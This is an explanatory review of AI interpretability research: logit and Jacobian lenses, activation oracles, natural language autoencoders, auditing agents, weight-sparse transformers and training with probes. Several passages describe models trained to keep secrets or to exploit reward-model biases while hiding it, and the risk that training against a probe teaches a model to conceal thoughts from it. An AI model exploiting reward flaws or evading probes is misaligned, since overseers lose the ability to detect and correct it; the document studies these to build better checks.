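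The logit lens works well near the end of a network but poorly near the start, because earlier layers may store the same information differently. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers. In the last layer, the first is the score for "yes" and the second is the score for "no", but a middle layer stores them in the opposite order and later layers swap them. A middle activation of (3, 0) then means "no", because later layers turn it into (0, 3), but the logit lens decodes it as "yes".

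One successor, the *tuned lens*, trains a correction for each layer so that the layer's reading matches the model's final output. Because the lens is trained to predict the output, it tends to miss the steps that lead there.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced another successor, the *Jacobian lens*. It corrects each layer with a matrix J that records how much each number in the last layer changes when someone slightly changes a number in the earlier one. In the example, increasing the first middle number raises only the second final number, and by the same amount, so

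J = (0 1; 1 0) and J × (3, 0) = (0, 3)

and the lens correctly reads "no". In a real network these effects vary with the text, so the researchers average them over 1,000 prompts. They include effects on later tokens as well as the next one. The result is a list of words that the activation generally disposes the model to say, whether now or later.

The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes its title from a theory about which information in the brain is available for speech and reasoning. In one test, a Claude model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. In tests of such swaps on 50 two-step questions,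 the model gave the answer that fitted the new intermediate step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps typically took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answers directly, which makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some "8".

The same paper has an example of information that is present but not always used. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these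 tasks, so its output alone could not have shown which tasks depended on that information.

The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines at roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were. So a concept's absence from the lens isn't good evidence that the model lacks it.

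The standard lens also has more basic limits. It can show only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The combinations of word directions it picks out never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the main claims and predicts that the lens will be a useful but limited tool, for example for suggesting why a model behaved oddly. That seems fair, because a ranked list of words can include "spider" without showing what the model is doing with the concept.

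### Asking in plain English

Researchers can get sentences instead of lists by giving the activations to a language model. *Patchscopes*, a method from 2024, does this without any training. A researcher takes an activation from one run and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", in place of a placeholder word. The researcher then treats the model's completion as an interpretation of the activation.

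Training the reader works much better. *LatentQA*, also from 2024, trains a reader on another model's activations, paired with questions and known answers. The answers are known because the researchers control what the other model is doing. For example, they instruct it to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and train the reader to answer questions about the assistant's tone.

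Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two more kinds of training pair:

| Source of the activations | Example question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with an instructed assistant | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction |
| A labelled text, such as a film review | Is this sentiment positive? | The label |
| Up to 20 tokens in a row from any text | Can you predict the next 10 tokens? | The rest of the text |

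The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many pairs as they like. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million pairs in total. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end processor.

The oracle is itself a copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v, followed by the question. After the second layer, a program changes the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder to

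h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h and adds it, so that activations from different sources arrive at a similar strength.

The most demanding tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading internals. In another, a model followed instructions hidden in a code and refused to reveal them. The oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These results are more impressive because the oracle was not trained on activations from secret-keeping models. The oracle also beat an untrained reader on seven kinds of classification that were not in its training.

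The oracle did worse on invented biographies. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It could state a fact such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for models with public weights and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The models with public weights could themselves answer open questions about these people more than 80% of the time, so an investigator would have done much better by asking them directly, at least when they would answer truthfully.

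### Whether the reader is reading

All these readers are fluent language models with knowledge of their own. A correct answer might come from the activations, but the reader might also have inferred the first model's input and answered from that, or guessed well. A wrong answer will sound just as confident, and the reader is then confabulating about another network much as people do about themselves.

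The simplest control is to give the question and the original text to a language model that receives no activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried this on tests that earlier researchers had used as evidence for reading activations. A typical question asks for the currency of a country that the text mentions. The table gives average accuracy on six kinds of fact:

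| Model | LatentQA training | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Reading activations brought no advantage on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which did about as well as the LatentQA reader on most kinds of fact. These results show that the LatentQA reader could pass such tests without learning anything about how the first model processes the text, though they don't prove that it reconstructs the text internally.

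Li and colleagues then used a target model and a reader that had learned different facts. When the reader had learned a fact that the target hadn't, it tended to answer from its own knowledge. This failure is especially serious for anyone trying to identify a particular model's beliefs.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, applied more controls to the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released:

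| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out the activations | On topics that Chinese models censor, answers were as good as before or better |
| Keep the words but change the model's internal state | The oracle gave the same yes-or-no answer in 53 of 54 cases |
| Change the earlier reasoning but keep the words being read | 8 of 15 answers changed correctly, but all 8 repeated a word from just before that point |

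For the second control, they gave a model a problem about a swimming pool that included either the pool's length and width, which were enough to solve it, or only its area, which was not. They then inserted the same neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning in both cases and asked the oracle whether the model was missing any information. The answers should have differed, but the oracle reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

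Some of the oracle's confabulations were stranger. When a model was calculating how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle's output was that the model was thinking about eggs laid by two hens. Before several different sums, the oracle predicted that the model was about to produce the number 10.

When Jakkli and colleagues slightly pushed a model's activations towards the concept of a pirate, an oracle detected this before any change appeared in the model's text. The oracle also chose the right explanation for a change of direction in a model's reasoning 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the words at that point. But the test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

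In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the training pairs. Many LatentQA questions ask for details that the activations probably don't contain, which teaches the oracle to guess. To make new pairs, they split a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the second half, aiming for questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from the activations on that text. This and other changes raised the oracle's score on a set of benchmark tasks from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

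Asking several times also helps. On a version of the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, the oracle would answer 194 and get 183 right, compared with 466 right if it answered all of them. An investigator who plans to act on the answers may well prefer the smaller but more reliable set.

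Bauer and colleagues also found that Qwen oracles often answer "no" to every question. On one test for flattery of the user, the original oracle's answers were right only half the time, no better than guessing. But when a case of flattery was compared with a case without it, the oracle's confidence in "yes" was higher for the flattery 83% of the time. Some oracles may therefore be better than their answers suggest. The tendency to answer "no" probably doesn't explain all of the earlier failures, since Jakkli and colleagues used the same kind of measure in their own flattery test and got only 55–60%.

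For a single well-defined question, a probe may still be the better choice. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on particular tasks, and the oracles consistently failed to beat simple probes. An oracle is more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

### Descriptions without a question

A reader asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can use the question itself to invent a plausible answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by removing the question. One language model, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the reconstruction error small, much as a sparse autoencoder's training does, but with English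 text in the middle instead of a list of features.

They score the result as

fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

Before the main training, both models train on summaries written by Claude, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Without this step, some early versions began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Full training raises the score to 0.6–0.8.

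Anthropic used the method to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model switched to it, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This suggested that training had taught the model to guess the user's "real" language. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are much stronger evidence than the descriptions.

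The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that does not appear in the passage. Claims are more often true when they concern general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recur at neighbouring tokens rather than appear once. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows whether these patterns also hold for claims about the model's internal processing.

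Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "a Korean king" when the text is about Korean archives. The reconstructor can learn that the phrase goes with such text and rebuild the activation accurately, although there is no king. The objection is sound, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves note that the training goal does not require descriptions to be faithful. They found that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true.

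It is less clear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. Chen slowed this increase in three model families by training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, rather than on one exact match.

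In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal things that a model can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's author, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. If the descriptions only repeated what was in the text, Qwen should not have done better with them. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the method's advantage here was over a fairly weak reader.

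They had less success with a question about causes. When Qwen gave a wrong answer after seeing a misleading hint, a judge used the descriptions to decide whether the hint was responsible. They checked the judge's decision by removing the hint and seeing whether Qwen's answer changed. Neither longer training nor improvements to the method made the judge noticeably better. Bazzani and Mossing cite another 2026 study in which several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how a model would respond to an edited prompt. They suspect that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, no tool that reads activations could supply it, and the surest way to learn whether a hint mattered is to remove it and run the model again.

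### Agents that choose their own questions

Someone still has to decide which activations to examine and what would count against an explanation. Researchers increasingly leave these decisions to AI agents.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to explain single neurons. The first reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and proposes every explanation that seems plausible. Others split these explanations into separate conditions and group similar ones. The last agent scores each explanation by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new text, then uses the score to rewrite it. Rewriting adds little after about five rounds. It raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

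Checking an explanation's predictions tests whether it is true, because a fluent but false explanation should predict badly. A correlation of 0.51 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The agents found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama, but they begin by collecting every plausible meaning, so this number is weak evidence that the neurons have several unrelated functions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent the harder task of finding out why a whole model misbehaves. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in the programs that score AI answers during training. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The agent, running on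 Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and use tools. It succeeded if its report showed that the target knew it was exploiting biases in the scoring program.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes won even without access to the target's training data. A typical winning agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the target's activations that mentioned known biases in the scoring program. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed features for single biases but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder helped agents find that idea but did not significantly increase the number of biases they listed. The layer also mattered, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the scoring program.

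Agents that could search only the early training documents, which included those about the invented study, did very well without any tool for reading activations. They searched for "reward model", the technical name for the scoring program, and found the study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later stages of training and looked mainly there.

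Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To check its judgement, two researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grading rules until Claude agreed with them, and then froze the rules. They had also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model being studied, because an earlier grader undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the tool they were testing, so it would help to have people outside the project grade the reports too.

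The verbaliser in this test also began as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study. It could have mentioned the study partly from that knowledge, not because the activation represented it. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the target's activations represented while it wrote the recipe. They could test this by giving the verbaliser activations from a model that had never learned about the study and counting how often the verbaliser still mentioned it.

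The computation required limits how widely agents can use such tools. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the practice stage. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript produces 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a transcript of that length about the practical limit, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Agents can search and summarise the descriptions faster than people can, but a false claim in the summary is harder to spot because few people will read the descriptions behind it.

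## Building and training networks to be easier to understand

Engineers would have less need for interpretability tools if they built networks to be easier to understand. The usual objection is that this would make the networks less accurate. The best-known argument for accepting lower accuracy comes from medicine.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a kind of linear model. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5.)

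Another of the models was a list of if-then rules, and one rule gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The pattern was in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra attention made them more likely to survive than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The neural networks had learned from the same records, so they had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar mistakes they didn't know about, so they chose logistic regression for real patients.

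Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural networks, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. Their new model had the form

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

where each f is a curve of any shape that training fits to one input, and a few further terms depend on pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at the graph of any f and see what it does. If the asthma term were −0.4, for example, having asthma would multiply the odds of death by e^−0.4, or about 0.67. The model did relearn the asthma pattern, and this time doctors could see it and remove it. The AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, which combine too many decision trees for anyone to read.

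Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma rule makes predictions about those records more accurate. Removing the rule lowers the measured accuracy on those records but makes the model safer to use.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data like these, where every column of a table already means something. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the proprietary program behind the risk score in Eric Loomis's case. Rudin expects such results because many different models often come close to the best possible accuracy on a dataset, and a large and varied collection of models probably includes a readable one. Finding it can take a lot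 of computing. But people who can read a model can also spot errors in the data, and correcting those may make the next model more accurate.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to images and language. "Asthma" means the same thing in every row of a table, but the 500th pixel may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next. Some other part of the system, usually a deep network, has to turn pixels into something like "fur" before a readable formula can use them. Rudin and colleagues have built image networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. People can inspect the comparisons, but an ordinary deep network still determines which parts look alike.

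### Named concepts and what leaks through them

A *concept bottleneck* makes a network predict named concepts first and compute its answer only from them. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues used one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. The network predicted clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and a second step turned these signs into a grade. If the second step adds 0.8 to the grade for bone spurs and the network has mistaken a shadow for a spur, a doctor can set that concept to zero, which lowers the grade by 0.8.

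The weakness of this design is *leakage*. Concept values are usually probabilities, which can carry extra information. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a probability of 0.91 in older patients and 0.96 in younger ones. Both values mean "yes", but a second step with large enough weights can use the difference to take age into account, although age is not on the list of concepts. Training the two steps together encourages this whenever the extra information improves the answer.

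*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how leakage can make an explanation numerically right but misleading. If a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, the explanation can show exactly how much the concept contributed to an output without revealing that gender played a part. Engineers can reduce leakage by rounding each concept to 0 or 1, or by training the second step on correct labels instead of the network's own predictions. Both remedies tend to reduce accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs.

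### Different neurons and different connections

Other designs leave the concepts for the network to find but try to make each neuron represent only one. In 2022 Anthropic researchers replaced the usual activation function with the *softmax linear unit*, which turns a neuron's total xᵢ into

xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) ÷ (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

where the sum runs over all n neurons in the layer. If four neurons have totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first comes out at 3.8. If the same amount is spread evenly, as 1, 1, 1 and 1, each comes out at only 0.25. A network therefore loses most of a feature's strength if it spreads the feature over several neurons.

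In blind ratings, more of the neurons seemed to have a single meaning, and the models performed about as well as before. But to keep performance up, the researchers had to add a step that rescales the layer's output. This step can restore small activations, so some features may have survived in mixed form unnoticed by the raters. Changes made for other reasons can also make networks easier to understand, as they seem to have done in the vision network that Cammarata retrained.

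*Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the connections. Each connection has its own learned curve instead of a single weight, and the units only add up what they receive. For positive numbers, for instance,

x × y = e^(ln x + ln y)

so such a network can multiply with two logarithm curves leading into one unit and an exponential curve leading out. A researcher can look at the three curves, recognise them and write down the formula. An ordinary network would approximate the product with many straight pieces, and nobody would recognise multiplication in its weights.

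Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection, appeal to scientists who hope to find a short formula in their data. There is much less reason to expect them to help with language, where a large network would have millions of curves and there is probably no short formula to find. Runpeng Yu and colleagues (2024) compared them with ordinary networks at equal size and with equal computation. Ordinary networks did better on images, text and sound, while Kolmogorov-Arnold networks were better at representing formulas.

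### Transformers with almost no connections

A third approach is to remove most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI in which nearly every weight is zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. The training works like this:

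1. Take an ordinary training step, which may change any weight.
2. In each matrix, keep the largest weights, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, gradually keeping fewer weights until the target is reached.

In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The program froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

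One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and 9 connections:

- One early neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark.
- A second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
- At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
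- A positive copy makes the model write a double mark, and a negative copy a single one.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model writes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to write only one bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes this mistake on long lists, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also made the complete model close a flat list with two brackets. The successful predictions are strong evidence for the explanation,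 and the result on ordinary models suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

These are the most readable circuits anyone has found in language models trained on real text. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of the project, compares them with a well-known circuit from 2022 that involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay notes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier researchers had to explain a model that already existed. It also says that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are much less readable than those in the published circuits. Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day.

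The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser without changing its size makes it more readable but less capable. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" and thinks the clean circuits are worth the drawback of having to train new models.

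They hope instead to learn about ordinary models indirectly. One way is to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for recurring patterns that leading models might share. Another is to train a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate its activations into those of an existing model and back. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are promising, but both tests used a four-layer model and very simple tasks.

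### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on simple stories. Sparse models clearly had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then found several signs that the search program can produce circuits the model doesn't use.

In one test, the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A model trained on stories would not have learned this rule, but the program still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The normal version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

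Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". Drori ran the search only on sentences that named one male and one female character. For these sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by using either the gender of the first character or the opposite of the second character's gender. The two rules give different answers when both characters have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't have been using the second rule, but many of the circuits were.

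Both results have the same cause. The program can choose among so many combinations of parts to delete that some give the right answers by chance, much as researchers who search enough explanations can find one for a random network. Drori set deleted parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. A commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the unneeded parts to delete, so that a circuit passes only if it works whatever happens to the rest. Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. The successful predictions about bracket counting suggest that at least some of the published circuits are real.

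In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when each weight matters instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, find the text where this changes the model's predictions most, and have a language model write a short rule describing that text, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.

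Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies undoes 0.009 of this, or 90%, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.002, or 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. The pass mark is 75%, and a rule that applies to more than half of all tokens is disqualified. The table shows how many nonzero weights reliably passed on new text:

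| Model | Share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they share a design and training text. Sparsity seems to help a lot, though at least 85% of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule. Some of those weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express, since the rules refer only to particular tokens and their neighbours. Even a perfect rule specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, the rules can give more detail than a label for a whole neuron. In one neuron that detects numbers, different incoming weights had rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

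### A language model with a list of concepts

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B, apparently the largest language model yet built for interpretability. It has 8 billion parameters and fills in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. The company first had to list about 33,000 concepts and label more than a trillion tokens of text with them.

Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into three parts, which come from named concepts, from unnamed concepts that it learned for itself, and from a remainder. The last step is linear, so the score of every possible word splits in the same way:

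score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

For instance, if the word "goal" has a score of 3.0, the concept "football" might account for 2.1 of it, an unnamed concept for 0.6 and the remainder for 0.3. This breakdown is exact, whereas a sparse autoencoder can only approximate a model that has already been trained.

On average, concepts account for 87.6% of the size of a score. But this figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, and the model has about three times as many unnamed ones. If "football" contributed 0.6 and the unnamed concept 2.1, the share would still be 90%, although a reader would understand far less. The breakdown also doesn't explain how the layers below detected that the text was about football. The concept module contains only about 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the rest.

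The table compares Steerling's average score on seven standard tests with those of other public models of similar size:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

Steerling scores about 6 points below the average of the other six models. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different training text, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much interpretability reduces performance. For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module. They report that the module has a small, fixed effect on how fast models improve with computing power, and that the penalty doesn't grow with size. However, the module made up about 89% of the smallest models' parameters, which distorts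 the trend, and Steerling did slightly worse than the trend predicted.

There is also direct evidence of a trade-off. When Madsen and colleagues tried forcing every output through the concepts, with no remainder, the network lost enough ability that they kept the remainder.

Having a direction for each concept did not at first give people control over the concepts. When the researchers added a concept's direction to a nearly finished model, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they added it. Further training on such changes raised the score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how well the text expresses the concept with how well it reads. Naming the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before the extra training.

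### Choosing what a network learns

Engineers could use interpretability tools to influence a network's training instead of changing its design. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from early 2026, calls this *intentional design*. Developers would work out what a network is about to learn from each example and keep only what they want it to learn.

A model trained on sums worked out in the voice of a pirate will get better at maths and also start talking like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire takes the push that training is about to give the activations and measures how far it points along each feature of a sparse autoencoder. If the push is (3, 4), the maths feature is (1, 0) and the pirate feature is (0, 1), then training is strengthening maths by 3 and pirate talk by 4.

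Goodfire reports that deleting the second part and training with (3, 0) eventually fails, because the examples still reward pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. The company therefore looks for methods that don't work against the training process. It mentions as an inspiration a method that adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training. The added direction already supplies the pirate talk, so the model doesn't need to learn it, and the researchers can remove the direction afterwards.

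*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that such methods have the best chance when a model could do nearly as well by learning what its developers want as by breaking the intervention. A weak intervention may then be enough, whereas it has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way for the model to do well. For example, a model that has to pass a set of software tests can either cheat or write good code. If writing good code is almost as easy, the intervention only has to make cheating slightly harder.

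### Training on the measure

Many safety researchers consider this kind of training dangerous. *goodfire and training on interpretability* summarises the standard worry, in which developers penalise bad thoughts they detect in a model's activations, and the model learns to have the same thoughts where the detector can't see them. Suppose a probe reads the first of two numbers, and the model represents a false claim as (1, 0). Training can bring the probe's reading to zero by stopping the model from making false claims, or by moving the representation to (0, 1), in which case the false claims continue. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect, since the model mentioned its shortcuts less and took more of them.

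The loss would be serious because many researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent check on finished models, and a check is no longer independent once developers have trained the model to pass it.

Goodfire accepts that naive versions of the method fail in this way. Its main response is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text written by the model in training, and the probe measures the copy's activations. The model in training can then raise its reward only by changing what it writes, because changes to its own representations don't otherwise affect the probe. It might still learn to write phrases that this setup scores wrongly.

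Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested this at Goodfire on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that, like others, sometimes states false facts. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then chose whether to keep, withdraw or correct each flagged claim, and other probes, running on the frozen copy, rewarded good withdrawals and corrections. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. If the original model had made 100, that would leave 42. The 58 that disappeared break down as follows:

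- 10 because training made the model less likely to state falsehoods,
- 35 because inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it made the rest more accurate, and
- 13 because the model fixed the claims.

So most of the improvement depends on keeping the probes running after training. Attaching them to the untrained model and inserting its corrections already gave a reduction of about 31%.

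Goodfire's essay also reports that after billions of tokens of training, the probe could still detect false claims from the trained model's own activations. This result matters more for the objection, because it is evidence that training with a probe need not ruin the probe. But the test was fairly easy, because the model was rewarded for making good corrections, not for avoiding detection. It also had little to gain from hiding its mistakes, unlike a model that does better on its task by deceiving people.

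Outside evidence makes such results harder to interpret in either direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes for detecting deception, which can reach an AUC of 0.96 or more on new cases. One such probe scored only 0.261, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, after training that had never targeted it. The way the probe was fitted may explain this score better than the model learning to hide the truth. Researchers often fit probes on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the probe may learn to recognise the answer the task calls for instead of the true one. If someone then instructs the model to say that Paris is in Germany, the probe will mark "Germany" as true and score worse than guessing, even if the model represents the truth as clearly as before. A probe can therefore fail even when training hasn't targeted it, and its failure doesn't prove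 that the model is hiding something.

Goodfire also suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to guide training and slower ones, such as activation oracles, to check the finished model. The company calls this hypothetical and points out that tools that share assumptions could fail together. Current activation oracles also often confabulate, so they would not yet be a reliable final check.

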